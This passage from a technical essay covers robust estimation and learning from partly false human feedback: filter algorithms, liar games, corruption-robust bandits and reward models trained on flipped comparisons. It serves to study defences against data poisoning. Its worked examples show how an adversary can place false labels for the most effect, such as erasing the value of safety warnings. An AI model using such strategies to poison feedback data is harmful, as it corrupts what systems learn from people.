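If a tenth of the raters score every quality 10 points above its true centre, no single score looks odd, since about one honest score in six is higher still. These raters don't stand out when the learner considers all 100 scores together, either. They are 100 points from the truth (10 × √100), and most honest raters are within 14 points of that same distance, because small random deviations on 100 qualities add up. A rule that discards distant raters would have to discard honest ones too.

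But the honest deviations point in different directions and cancel, while the false ones all point the same way and move the mean by 1 point on each quality, or 10 points in total. Taking the median of each quality separately increases the error. The median depends only on how many scores fall on each side of it, so it moves by 1.4 points on each quality, or 14 in total. In general, the error of this coordinatewise median can grow as ε√*d*, and so can that of the geometric median, which minimises the sum of distances to all the raters' scores.

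The floor does not grow with *d*. An estimator that John Tukey proposed in the 1970s reaches it, up to a constant factor. For each candidate centre, the learner splits the raters with a flat boundary through that point at every possible angle, and records the smallest share of raters found on one side. Tukey's median is the candidate for which this share is largest. A group of liars who all push the same way cannot move it far, because the learner checks the direction in which they push. But there are infinitely many directions, and computing Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in *d*. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a method that checks a finite set of directions, but the size of that set grows exponentially with *d*.

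For decades before 2016, every fast method had an error that grew as √*d*. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, reached an error of order ε√(log *d*) in polynomial time. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, reached ε√(log(1/ε)), which does not depend on the number of dimensions.

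### The filter algorithm

Both methods use the fact that liars cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If liars make up a share ε of the raters, their ratings must be on average *s*/ε away in some direction to move the mean by a distance *s* in that direction, which adds about *s*²/ε to the variance there. In the example above, the liars move the mean by 10 points, so they add about 1,000 to a variance that should be 100.

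The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean of the remaining ratings and their covariance matrix, which records how the qualities vary together.
2. Find the direction in which the ratings vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the matrix, and computers find it quickly.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest data would produce, return the mean and stop.
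4. Otherwise, measure how far each rating lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are several times as many ratings as a bell curve allows, discard those ratings, and go back to the first step.

With the false ratings above, the first pass finds a variance of about 990 along the direction in which every quality rises together. The false ratings are 90 points from the mean in that direction, or nine standard deviations. A bell curve puts almost no ratings that far out, so the filter discards all the false ones.

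A cautious adversary could place the liars only 20 points out. The variance would then be about 126, which might pass the test, but the mean would move by only 2 points. The filter doesn't need to catch every liar, since those it misses can do only limited damage. If the largest remaining variance exceeds the honest value by a factor of 1 + λ, the error in standard deviations is at most of order

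$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}$$

The filter also discards some honest ratings. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, when ε is small enough, fewer than a third of the ratings discarded in any round are honest. Over the whole run, the learner therefore loses fewer than half as many honest ratings as there are false ones. If every rater is honest and the bell-curve assumption holds, a large sample passes the first test and the filter returns the ordinary mean, so the loss in learning efficiency is close to zero.

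Lai and colleagues use the variance differently. In the half of the directions where the ratings vary least, liars cannot have moved the mean much, so the learner accepts the mean there. It then repeats the procedure on the other half until one direction remains, where it takes the median. Their program handled 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

The first version of the filter needed far more data than the theoretical minimum. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the requirement to about *d*/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner needs that many to reach an error of ε even when every rater is honest, so robustness requires little extra data here. Its main drawback is the error that remains however much data the learner has.

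They also tested the filter on artificial data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 dimensions. Its error was almost the same as that of the mean of the honest points alone, while the errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the number of dimensions. This is consistent with the floor, because none of the several kinds of false data they tried was the undetectable kind in the two-truths argument. They also had to tune the filter, because a direct implementation of the theory often removed no outliers.

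A test on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans showed a more troubling error. An earlier study had found that plotting the main patterns in these data roughly reproduces the map of Europe. The researchers added false points, which ruined the map. The filter largely restored it but also discarded some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people came from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. For a value learner, this is the same neglect of honest minorities that affects robust estimates of a single score. It happens here because a small group with unusual values increases the variance in one direction, as a group of liars does.

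### What fast algorithms give up

The filter's error exceeds the theoretical floor by a factor of order √(log(1/ε)), which is about 1.5 when ε is 10% and 2.1 when it is 1%. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) examines whether a fast algorithm could avoid this loss. It considers statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through averages, such as the average product of two scores. Most standard methods, including the filter, fit this description or have a version that does.

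They proved that any such algorithm needs more than polynomial time to improve on the filter's rate if the adversary can delete honest ratings as well as add false ones. In their proof, the adversary hides the false data in one unknown direction. The data match the mean, variance and several higher moments of a normal distribution along that direction, and are exactly normal in every perpendicular direction. High-dimensional spaces have exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and an average that tests one of them gives almost no information about the rest. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) establishes a similar trade-off by hiding a small shifted group in a random direction. If the adversary can only add ratings, however, a polynomial-time algorithm can reach an error of order ε. In either case, requiring a fast algorithm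 adds little error when estimating a mean.

Fast algorithms need more extra data when the learner expects only a few qualities to matter. If *k* of the *d* true centres differ from a known baseline, a fast algorithm can find those centres from about *k* log *d* honest samples. With contamination, that number is still enough in principle, but the known fast algorithms need about *k*² log *d*. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that this gap is nearly unavoidable for statistical-query algorithms. With 30 relevant qualities and contaminated data, a fast learner needs roughly 30 times as much data as a slow one.

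Allowing for false ratings makes some tasks need more data, even with unlimited computing power. If the ratings are honest, a developer needs on the order of √*d* samples to detect whether an update changed raters' average judgement by at least some fixed amount, without learning how it changed. The same paper proves that if a small constant share of the ratings may be false, every method needs on the order of *d* samples. With 10,000 qualities, that is about 100 times as many, ignoring constants, and detecting a change then takes about as many samples as measuring it.

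Recent work has found similar gaps in regression, the problem closest to fitting a reward model. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) considers honest ratings that follow a linear rule exactly, mixed with errors unrelated to the answers' features. In principle, the learner can recover the rule exactly even when most ratings are wrong. If a share α of the ratings is honest, the data needed grows as 1/α, but the paper's lower bound suggests that for fast algorithms it grows as 1/α², a further factor of ten when 10% of ratings are honest. Fast methods are also improving. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives one for normally distributed features that needs fewer than about *d*² samples, along with new lower bounds.

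The evidence for these gaps varies in strength. A statistical-query bound is a theorem about a broad class of algorithms, but an algorithm outside the class could still do better. Researchers also test whether low-degree polynomials in the data can detect a pattern, and take failure as a sign that no fast algorithm can. This second type of evidence has weakened. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproved precise versions of the conjecture behind it. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) identified a problem in robust statistics that a fast algorithm can solve, although the polynomial test suggests that none can.

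Other lower bounds relied on an assumption that has since been refuted. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) used a stronger version of the hypothesis to bound the running time of learning classifiers that withstand small changes to their inputs. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and therefore the stronger version, in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The bound on classifiers may still be true, but it needs another proof. The statistical-query bounds do not use the hypothesis. The error floor does not depend on any assumption about computation, because the two-truths argument applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power.

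## Choosing questions when some answers are lies

The estimators described so far work from a fixed set of scores. A learner that asks its questions one at a time can recheck a doubtful answer, or word the next question to test several earlier answers at once. But a false answer can also do more damage, since it affects which questions the learner asks later.

### Twenty questions with a liar

The simplest model of such a learner is a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be false. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces the game to two mathematicians who seem to have invented it independently. Alfréd Rényi described it in 1961 with a given percentage of wrong answers. Stanisław Ulam later asked, in an autobiography, how many questions it would take to find a number between one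 and a million if the answerer could lie once or twice. Pelc thought it hard to give a practical example with intentional lies, apart from wartime interference with communications, but raters with a stake in what a system learns are another example.

If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the number of candidates and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Pelc had proved in 1987 that one possible lie raises the number to 25, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie*, give a short proof. The lower limit comes from counting. If the questioner asks *q* questions, each object can produce *q* + 1 different sequences of answers: one without a lie, and one for each question on which the lie could fall. No sequence may belong to two objects, and there are only 2^*q* sequences, so for *n* objects

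$$n\,(q+1) \le 2^q$$

With 24 questions there is room for only 671,088 objects, and with 25 there is room for 1,290,555.

To find the object in 25 questions, the questioner first uses 20 on an ordinary halving search, as if all the answers were true. That leaves 21 candidates: one that fits every answer and 20 that each fit all but one. The next question is whether the object is among a group of 12, consisting of the candidate that fits every answer and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, ten candidates remain. Each of them implies one lie, so the remaining answers must be true and four more questions are enough. If the answer is yes, the 12 candidates in the group remain, and the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group. These last five questions are efficient because each one tests many earlier answers at once.

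The same kind of count gives a minimum of 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three, and the best strategies achieve both numbers. The last column of the table shows how much the total depends on which questions are allowed. Its figures follow from a theorem in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) about a questioner who numbers the objects in binary and may ask about only one digit at a time.

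| Lies allowed | Questions needed, any yes-or-no question | Questions needed, one digit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | 62 |
| 3 | 33 | 83 |

A lie about one digit never conflicts with the answers about other digits, so the questioner can catch it only by repeating the question. A developer who asks raters about one quality of an answer at a time has the same difficulty if the qualities are unrelated. Better questions can still be fairly simple. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) shows that with three lies and a large enough set of numbers, the questioner can match the best possible strategy by asking only whether the number falls in any of up to four intervals.

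Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, found a general bound. Even if every question has to be a comparison ("is it less than 500,000?"), a questioner facing up to *E* lies needs no more than

$$\log_2 n + E\log_2\log_2 n + O(E\log_2 E)$$

questions. For a million objects, log₂ log₂ *n* is about 4.3, which is close to the four or five extra questions per lie in the table. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, later proved that the same algorithm needs at most a constant multiple of log *n* + *E* comparisons, so even a large number of lies adds only a fixed number of questions per lie.

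### Lies in proportion to the questions

A rater who keeps answering can keep lying, so it is often more realistic to assume a limit on the share of false answers than on their number. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that if the liar may answer falsely less than a third of the time, the questioner can be sure of winning with a number of questions proportional to log *n*. If the limit is a third or more, no number of questions guarantees a win.

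A game with 30 questions and ten permitted lies shows why. The liar keeps three objects as candidates and always gives an answer that fits at least two of them, so each answer counts as a lie against at most one. If one object reaches eleven lies, the liar drops it. At most 19 of the 30 answers can then count against the other two, and the liar can divide these so that neither object has more than ten. At least two objects are therefore still possible under the rules when the questions run out.

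Dhagat and colleagues give a strategy that works whenever the share of lies *r* is below a third. The questioner keeps a chain of trusted answers, each of which narrows the range of candidates. To narrow it further, the questioner asks whether the object is in the left half of the current range and, after a no, whether it is in the right half. If both answers are no, they contradict the earlier answer that placed the object in this range. At least one of the three must be a lie, so the questioner discards all three and goes back a step. Each lie can therefore waste two honest answers, but it cannot waste more. The strategy needs at most

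$$\frac{2\log_2 n + 1}{1-3r}$$

questions, rounded up. For a million objects, that is 59 questions when 10% of the answers may be lies, 410 at 30% and 4,100 at 33%.

The threshold falls to a quarter if the liar sees all the questions before answering any. At exactly a quarter, the questioner can still win, but the number of questions grows in proportion to *n* instead of log *n*. A developer who sends raters a complete questionnaire can tolerate a smaller share of lies than one who chooses each question after seeing the last reply. If the share of lies may not exceed *r* at any point in the game, the threshold rises to a half, because the liar can no longer save up lies for when they do the most harm. A platform that audits raters continuously comes closer to this rule than one that audits them at the end.

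Restricting the questions can also make the game unwinnable well below these thresholds. Dhagat and colleagues proved that a questioner who may ask about only one digit at a time cannot win with more than 512 objects when 10% of the answers may be lies, even with unlimited questions.

### Lies at random

Rényi's original game, with random errors, is easier for the questioner. Suppose that each answer is false with probability *p*, independently of the others. A true answer to a well-chosen question carries one bit of information. An answer that may be false carries 1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where

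$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the uncertainty about whether it is false. The questioner therefore needs about 1/(1 − *H*(*p*)) times as many questions as with honest answers. At *p* = 0.1 this factor is 1.9, so finding one object in a million takes about 38 questions, plus a margin that depends on how confident the questioner wants to be. Complete certainty is impossible, because every answer might be false.

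The difference between random errors and deliberate lies grows with the error rate. When a third of the answers are false at random, the factor is about 12 and the search takes roughly 245 questions. A deliberate liar who gives the same share of false answers can prevent the questioner from ever finding the object.

The random model also assumes that repeating a question gives a fresh chance of a true answer, but a rater who has misunderstood an instruction will probably give the same wrong answer again. Raters may also disagree persistently about some kinds of question and hardly at all about others, which makes choosing the questions much less useful.

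### When noise removes the advantage of choosing

Suppose a learner wants to find the length at which raters stop judging a chatbot's answers too short. In active learning, the learner chooses which answers to have labelled. If all raters share one threshold, a halving search needs seven labels to locate it closely enough that fewer than 1% of answers are on the wrong side. If the answers are chosen at random, the learner needs about 300 labels to reach the same accuracy with 95% confidence, because at least one labelled answer has to fall very close to the threshold by chance.

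Now suppose that raters agree about very short and very long answers, but split 52.5% to 47.5% on the fifth of answers that are of medium length. The threshold that matches the most labels is at one end of this disputed range, and the majority there determines which end. Even the best threshold contradicts about 9.5% of all labels, and choosing the wrong end adds one percentage point. Because the margin is so small, the learner needs about 1,100 labels to identify the majority with 95% confidence, and it can't avoid this by choosing answers more cleverly.

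More generally, let ν be the share of labels that even the best threshold contradicts, and δ the extra error the learner wants to avoid. A disputed range that covers about 2ν of the answers, with a margin of about δ/(4ν) on either side of an even split, produces these values. The number of labels needed to detect a margin grows as the inverse square of its size. An active learner therefore needs at least on the order of

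$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\delta}\right)^2$$

labels, compared with log₂(1/δ) when raters agree. In the table, the disputed range always covers a fifth of the answers, and the split gets closer to even from one row to the next.

| Extra error to avoid | Raters agree, learner chooses | Raters agree, random labels | Disputed range, learner chooses | Disputed range, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 300 | 1,100 | 5,400 |
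| 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 | 110,000 | 540,000 |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30,000 | 11 million | 54 million |

When raters agree, choosing the questions cuts the number of labels more than 40-fold in the first row and more than 2,000-fold in the last. With a disputed range, it cuts the number only fivefold, because a fifth of randomly chosen answers fall in the range anyway.

A 10% noise rate does less damage than this if the errors are independent and every label is equally likely to be wrong. A halving search then still works with about twice as many labels. But an adversary who controls a tenth of all potential labels can choose where the errors go, and can falsify half of the labels in a range that covers a fifth of the answers. An active learner will send most of its questions to that range because it is uncertain there. Since half of the replies will be false, it can't learn where in the range honest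 raters would put the threshold. Its safest guess is the middle, which may still misjudge a tenth of all answers however many labels it collects. Active learning is efficient because it concentrates on uncertain cases, but this also gives the adversary's labels influence out of proportion to their overall share.

### A budget for corruption

A deployed chatbot has to act while it learns. Theorists study this as a bandit problem. In each of *K* rounds, the learner picks an action and sees a reward for that action only. In the linear version, *d* numbers called features describe each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. An adversary can alter the rewards the learner sees, and the corruption budget *C* is the total amount of alteration over all rounds. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a budget of 100 can turn 100 perfect scores into zeros or lower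 1,000 scores by 0.1 each. Regret here counts the true rewards in every round, including rounds with dishonest users.

The standard method for honest rewards estimates the weights from past rounds, predicts a reward for each available action, and adds a bonus that grows with the learner's uncertainty about that action. It then picks the action with the highest total. The bonus makes the learner try unfamiliar actions until it has enough data on them, and the method's regret is of order *d*√*K*. But as in regression, a false reward has the most influence where the learner has the least data. Some earlier robust methods widened the margin of uncertainty in proportion to *C*, which also multiplied the regret by *C*.

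He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead give less weight to rewards from uncertain actions. Let *x* be the features of the action in round *k*, and let the matrix Σ record the features of all earlier actions with their weights. The uncertainty *u* and the weight *w* of the new reward are

$$u = \sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}, \qquad w = \min\{1,\ \tau/u\}$$

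where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. On the scale that the learner uses for its uncertainty, altering a reward by an amount *c* moves the estimate by at most *wu*|*c*|, which is never more than τ|*c*|. All the corruption together moves it by at most τ*C*.
2. Setting τ to about √*d*/*C* keeps this shift below about √*d*, which is roughly the uncertainty that honest noise already causes. The bonus therefore needs to grow only by a constant factor.
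3. Giving rewards less weight slows the learner down, so it spends longer exploring. The extra regret is of order *d*^1.5/τ, which equals *dC* for this choice of τ.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{K} + dC$$

Earlier work had proved that no method can improve on *d*√*K* with honest feedback, or on *dC* against this adversary, even if the learner knows *C*. The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to logarithmic factors when the budget is known.

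Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret from honest noise in a run of 1,000,000 rounds with ten features is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. A budget of 100 adds 1,000, a budget of 1,000 adds 10,000, and a budget of 10,000 adds 100,000. A bound of order *dC*√*K* would allow a regret of 1,000,000 at a budget of 100, which is no guarantee when rewards range from 0 to 1.

The average regret per round shrinks to zero only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the adversary can reverse a constant 1% of the rewards, the corruption term stays at 0.1 per round however long the run lasts. This is another error floor, and it grows with the number of features.

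The analysis by He and colleagues also assumes that honest noise rarely produces extreme values. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, drop this assumption by combining a similar weighting with Huber's penalty. When the noise has finite variance, their regret has the same order, *d*√*K* + *dC*. With heavier tails, both terms grow. If the noise has finite moments only up to order 1.5, their bound for the same run rises from 10,000 plus 10*C* to 100,000 plus 100*C*, so each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound.

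### When the budget is unknown

A developer rarely knows how much feedback an adversary will alter, but can run the algorithm with a guess in place of *C*. He and colleagues show that the regret is then of order *d*√*K* plus *d* times the guess, provided that the true budget is no larger than the guess. If it is larger, the regret can grow in proportion to *K*. A guess of √*K*, or 1,000 in the example, keeps the regret at the same order as with honest noise alone. But it covers only a thousandth of the rewards, and a higher guess raises the upper bound on regret even if nobody attacks.

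No learner can avoid this trade-off by adjusting to the attack as it happens. He et al. prove that if a method guarantees regret of at most *R* on honest feedback, some adversary with a budget of order *R*/*d* can make the method's regret linear in *K*.

Suppose that a chatbot can answer in ten unrelated styles. Style A earns 0.5 per answer and the other nine earn 0.3. A learner whose regret is at most 10,000 over a million answers can use the other nine styles at most 50,000 times, so it uses at least one of them, say B, no more than about 5,600 times. Now suppose that B actually earns 0.7, but an adversary subtracts 0.4 whenever the learner uses it. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way and loses at least 0.2 on almost every answer. The adversary subtracts a total of about 2,200 and causes a regret of about 200,000. The learner is easy to deceive about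 B because it seldom tries styles that look bad, which also keeps its regret low when feedback is honest.

A method that accepts more regret on honest feedback can explore more, which lets it withstand a larger budget. The table shows this trade-off for a million rounds and ten features, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Regret accepted on honest feedback | Average per round | Corruption the method can withstand | Share of rewards fully reversed |
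|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (*d*√*K*) | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 31,600 (*K*^0.75) | 0.03 | 3,160 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 30,000 | 3% |

The algorithm of He and colleagues achieves every row of the table if the developer sets the guess to *R*/*d*, so no method in this setting offers a better tradeoff, up to constants and logarithms. This tradeoff is still much worse than the one for averaging scores, where Huber's estimator gave up 5% of its efficiency and withstood a far larger share of false data. A bandit learner can't check the rewards of actions it doesn't take, and taking them worsens its results.

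The adversary in this argument sees the learner's action before deciding whether to alter the reward. An adversary who had to commit in advance wouldn't know when the learner would use B, so it would have to plan the alteration for all million rounds, for a total corruption of 400,000. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of adversary when the learner knows the budget. If the adversary commits first, the corruption term falls from *dC* to √*d*·*C*, or from 10,000 to about 3,200 for a budget of 1,000 in the example. Only a learner that chooses partly at random gets this reduction, since the adversary can predict the choices of a deterministic one. A learner that doesn't know the budget can still achieve regret of order *d*√*K* + *dC* against an adversary who commits first. Raters normally see an answer before they judge it, so the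 more powerful adversary, who sees the action first, is usually the right model for human feedback.

### Flipped comparisons

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, extend these results to pairwise preferences. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows two actions in each round and learns only which one the rater prefers. The adversary sees the pair and the true preference, and may flip up to *C* preferences over the run. Regret counts the shortfall of both actions. The learner fits its reward function with the standard technique for learning from comparisons, but gives less weight to comparisons whose result it finds hard to predict, using the same formula as before. It also has the advantage of choosing its comparisons, which a developer with a fixed dataset can't do.

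When the learner knows *C*, its regret is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{K} + dC}{\kappa}$$

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability of preference. Where the curve is nearly flat, raters choose the better answer almost every time whether its lead is large or very large, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/κ is about 9.5 if reward gaps never exceed 2, and about 57 if they can reach 4.

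Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for methods that must work for every curve with a slope of at least κ. Their proof uses a straight line with slope κ over the relevant range, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where the two answers are equally good. A second algorithm takes advantage of this, since a good learner soon compares mostly good answers with one another, where the curve is steep. This removes κ from the part of the regret that grows with √*K*, but not from the corruption term, because an adversary can save its flips for comparisons where the curve is nearly flat. With a million comparisons, ten features and reward gaps of up to 2, the corruption term then overtakes the √*K* term at about 105 flips. For numerical rewards, it did so at 1,000. Because the lower bound was proved for a straight line, it does not rule out a better algorithm that reduces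 the corruption term under Bradley–Terry.

When the number of flips is unknown, the developer again has to guess it. Di and colleagues find that, as with numerical rewards, regret is near-optimal if the true number stays below the guess but may be linear if it goes above.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies honest raters whose errors in perceiving the answers shrink with practice. The error in round *t* is at most of order *t*^(ρ−1) for some ρ between 0 and 1, so the total over *K* rounds is at most of order *K*^ρ. Even if the learner knows ρ, its regret is at least of order *d* times the larger of √*K* and *K*^ρ, and the paper's algorithm matches this apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work had found the same order for an adversary with the same total error, though Cheng and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because their reward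 functions are curved and the earlier ones were not. Still, the result suggests that the total amount of error matters more than the motive behind it, as long as the errors can all point the wrong way.

Corrupted comparisons do more harm when the developer cares most about bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that maximises its average reward over the worst share *s* of cases, for example the worst 20%. After each run of a task, a rater compares the result with one fixed reference, and an adversary may flip up to *C* of these comparisons. If the learner knows how its actions affect the task, its regret is at most of order

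$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{s}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa s}$$

When *s* = 0.2, the first term is about 2.2 times as large as it is for the ordinary average, and the corruption term is five times as large. When *s* = 0.05, the factors are about 4.5 and 20. An adversary can concentrate its flips on the cases that determine the worst outcomes, and each error there counts up to 1/*s* times as much. These are upper bounds with no matching lower bound, so a better method might reduce the corruption term.

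Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial task with two reward features, using 6,000 comparisons, 20 of them flipped, and *s* = 0.2. Across four kinds of attack, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. A third method, which treated every comparison as honest, sometimes had less regret than the robust methods because it had a narrower margin of uncertainty and so explored less. But the true reward function stayed within that margin in eight of ten trials with 60 flips, and in none with 80. A learner can therefore perform well for thousands of rounds even when its estimate of its own uncertainty is badly wrong.

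## Training reward models on partly false comparisons

A developer who trains a reward model on an existing set of comparisons cannot ask follow-up questions or choose which pairs to show, so any defence against false labels has to come from how the model fits the data. How much that defence reduces learning efficiency depends mainly on whether the false labels are random or placed by an adversary.

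### Flips at a known rate

Suppose that chance reverses each label with probability ε, and that the developer knows ε. If honest raters would pick answer A over B with probability σ(*g*), where *g* is the gap in reward and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, a label favours A with probability

$$q(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(g)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)$$

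The flips flatten the curve by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The information that one label carries about *g* is the squared slope of *q* divided by the variance of the label:

$$I(g) = \frac{q'(g)^2}{q(1-q)} = (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{\sigma'(g)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

When the two answers are equally good, σ′ is 1/4 and *q* is 1/2. The information is then (1 − 2ε)²/4, compared with 1/4 for an honest label, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

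If 55% of honest raters prefer A, their margin over an even split is 5 points. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks it to 4 points, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 1. The number of labels needed to measure a margin grows as the inverse square of its size, so a comparison that needs 384 honest labels needs 600 with 10% flipped and 9,604 with 40% flipped. The last two columns of the table show the data needed as a multiple of the honest case.

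| Flip rate | Labels for A when 55% of honest raters prefer it | Data needed, near-even choices | Data needed, 95% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 53% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 52% | 6.3 | 29 |
| 40% | 51% | 25 | 127 |

Flipped votes do more harm when the choice is one-sided. If 95% of honest raters prefer A, the size of the gap between A and B can be estimated only from how often raters pick B. Flipping 10% of the votes raises B's share from 5% to 14%, and most of the votes for B are then false.

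Still, more data can cover this cost as long as the rate is known and below one half.

### Flips that an adversary chooses

Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. Random flips at 10% lower the observed share to 68.4%, and the developer can recover the true 73% with the formula above. An adversary who can flip 10% of the labels will instead change only votes for A, which lowers the share to 63%. Correcting for random flips then gives 66%, still below the true share. A developer who sees 63% and knows only that up to 10% of the labels are false can conclude that the honest share is between 53% and 73%, or that the gap is between 0.1 and 1. The same kind of error floor limits estimates of a mean.

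An adversary can also choose which comparisons to falsify. If 2% of the comparisons concern medical advice, an adversary who controls 2% of the labels can reverse all of them, and the reward model will still agree with 98% of honest judgements.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, tested a harsh form of label corruption on simulated robots. They generated labels from a known reward and flipped those on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. With ordinary training and 6.25% of labels flipped, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah earned 94% of the return it earned when trained on the true reward. It earned 84% with 12.5% of labels flipped, and only 9% with 25% flipped.

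### Guarantees that depend on coverage

The medical example suggests that the harm depends on how thoroughly the honest data cover whatever the adversary attacks. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) formalized this for a fixed dataset in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Each comparison is between two runs of a task, and the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features with unknown weights. An attacker who has seen the whole dataset may rewrite a share ε of it, both features and labels.

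Their method first filters out suspicious features, much as the filter algorithm does for means. It then fits the reward by trimmed likelihood:

1. Compute how probable each label is under the current reward function.
2. Set aside the share ε of labels with the lowest probability.
3. Refit the reward function to the rest, and repeat until the fit improves by less than ε².

Finally, the learner picks a policy. Where coverage is weak, it picks the one that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The guarantee limits how far this policy's reward falls short of the best policy's. The shortfall has a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√*N* with *N* comparisons, plus a floor that depends on coverage:

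| What the data must cover | Floor grows as | Comparisons needed grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the space of features | about ε | 1/ε² |
| The average features of the best policy, under a strict measure | √ε | 1/ε² |
| The directions that the best policy uses, in proportion | ε^(1/4) | 1/ε³ |

With full coverage, false labels push the estimated weights with a force of order ε. Honest labels push back in proportion to the error times a constant ξ, which measures how well the data test the least tested direction. The forces balance when the error is of order ε/ξ. This bound is useless if ξ may be close to zero, and the learner then has to rely on the overall fit. Mandal and colleagues prove that the average log-likelihood of their estimate is within order ε of the true reward's. But near the truth, the loss of fit grows as the square of the error in the reward gaps, so that error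 can still be of order √ε.

For example, suppose that safety warnings distinguish the two answers in only 2% of comparisons. An adversary who controls 1% of the labels can flip half of these at random, so that the labels favor warnings only half the time and the reward model assigns them no value. If the best policy gives a full warning in 2% of its answers, this mistake loses an average of 2% of a full warning's value per answer. If the best policy instead includes a warning at 14% strength in every answer, the loss is 14%. Both policies are about equally well covered by the data, because coverage depends on the average squared strength and 0.14² is about 0.02. In general, an adversary who controls a share ε of the labels can hide a feature that distinguishes the answers in 2ε of the comparisons, causing an average loss of up to √(2ε) of the feature's full value.

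The exponent of 1/4 comes from the algorithm. Mandal and colleagues use an existing robust planning method that returns only approximate values, so they estimate slopes by comparing values at nearby points. Moving the points closer together magnifies the errors in the values, but moving them apart makes the slope estimate less accurate. As a result, an error of √ε in the values becomes an error of ε^(1/4) in the result. A planning method that returns slopes directly brings the error back to √ε, though it needs a different coverage condition.

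The guarantee for full coverage is also weaker than "about ε" suggests. That phrase leaves out a factor of roughly 9 when ε is 1%, which makes the bound hardly better than √ε at that level. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. Because the feature vectors have limited length, *d* features must share the coverage, so ξ can be at most of order 1/*d*. Under this theorem, a reward model with thousands of features could therefore tolerate only a very small share of false comparisons.

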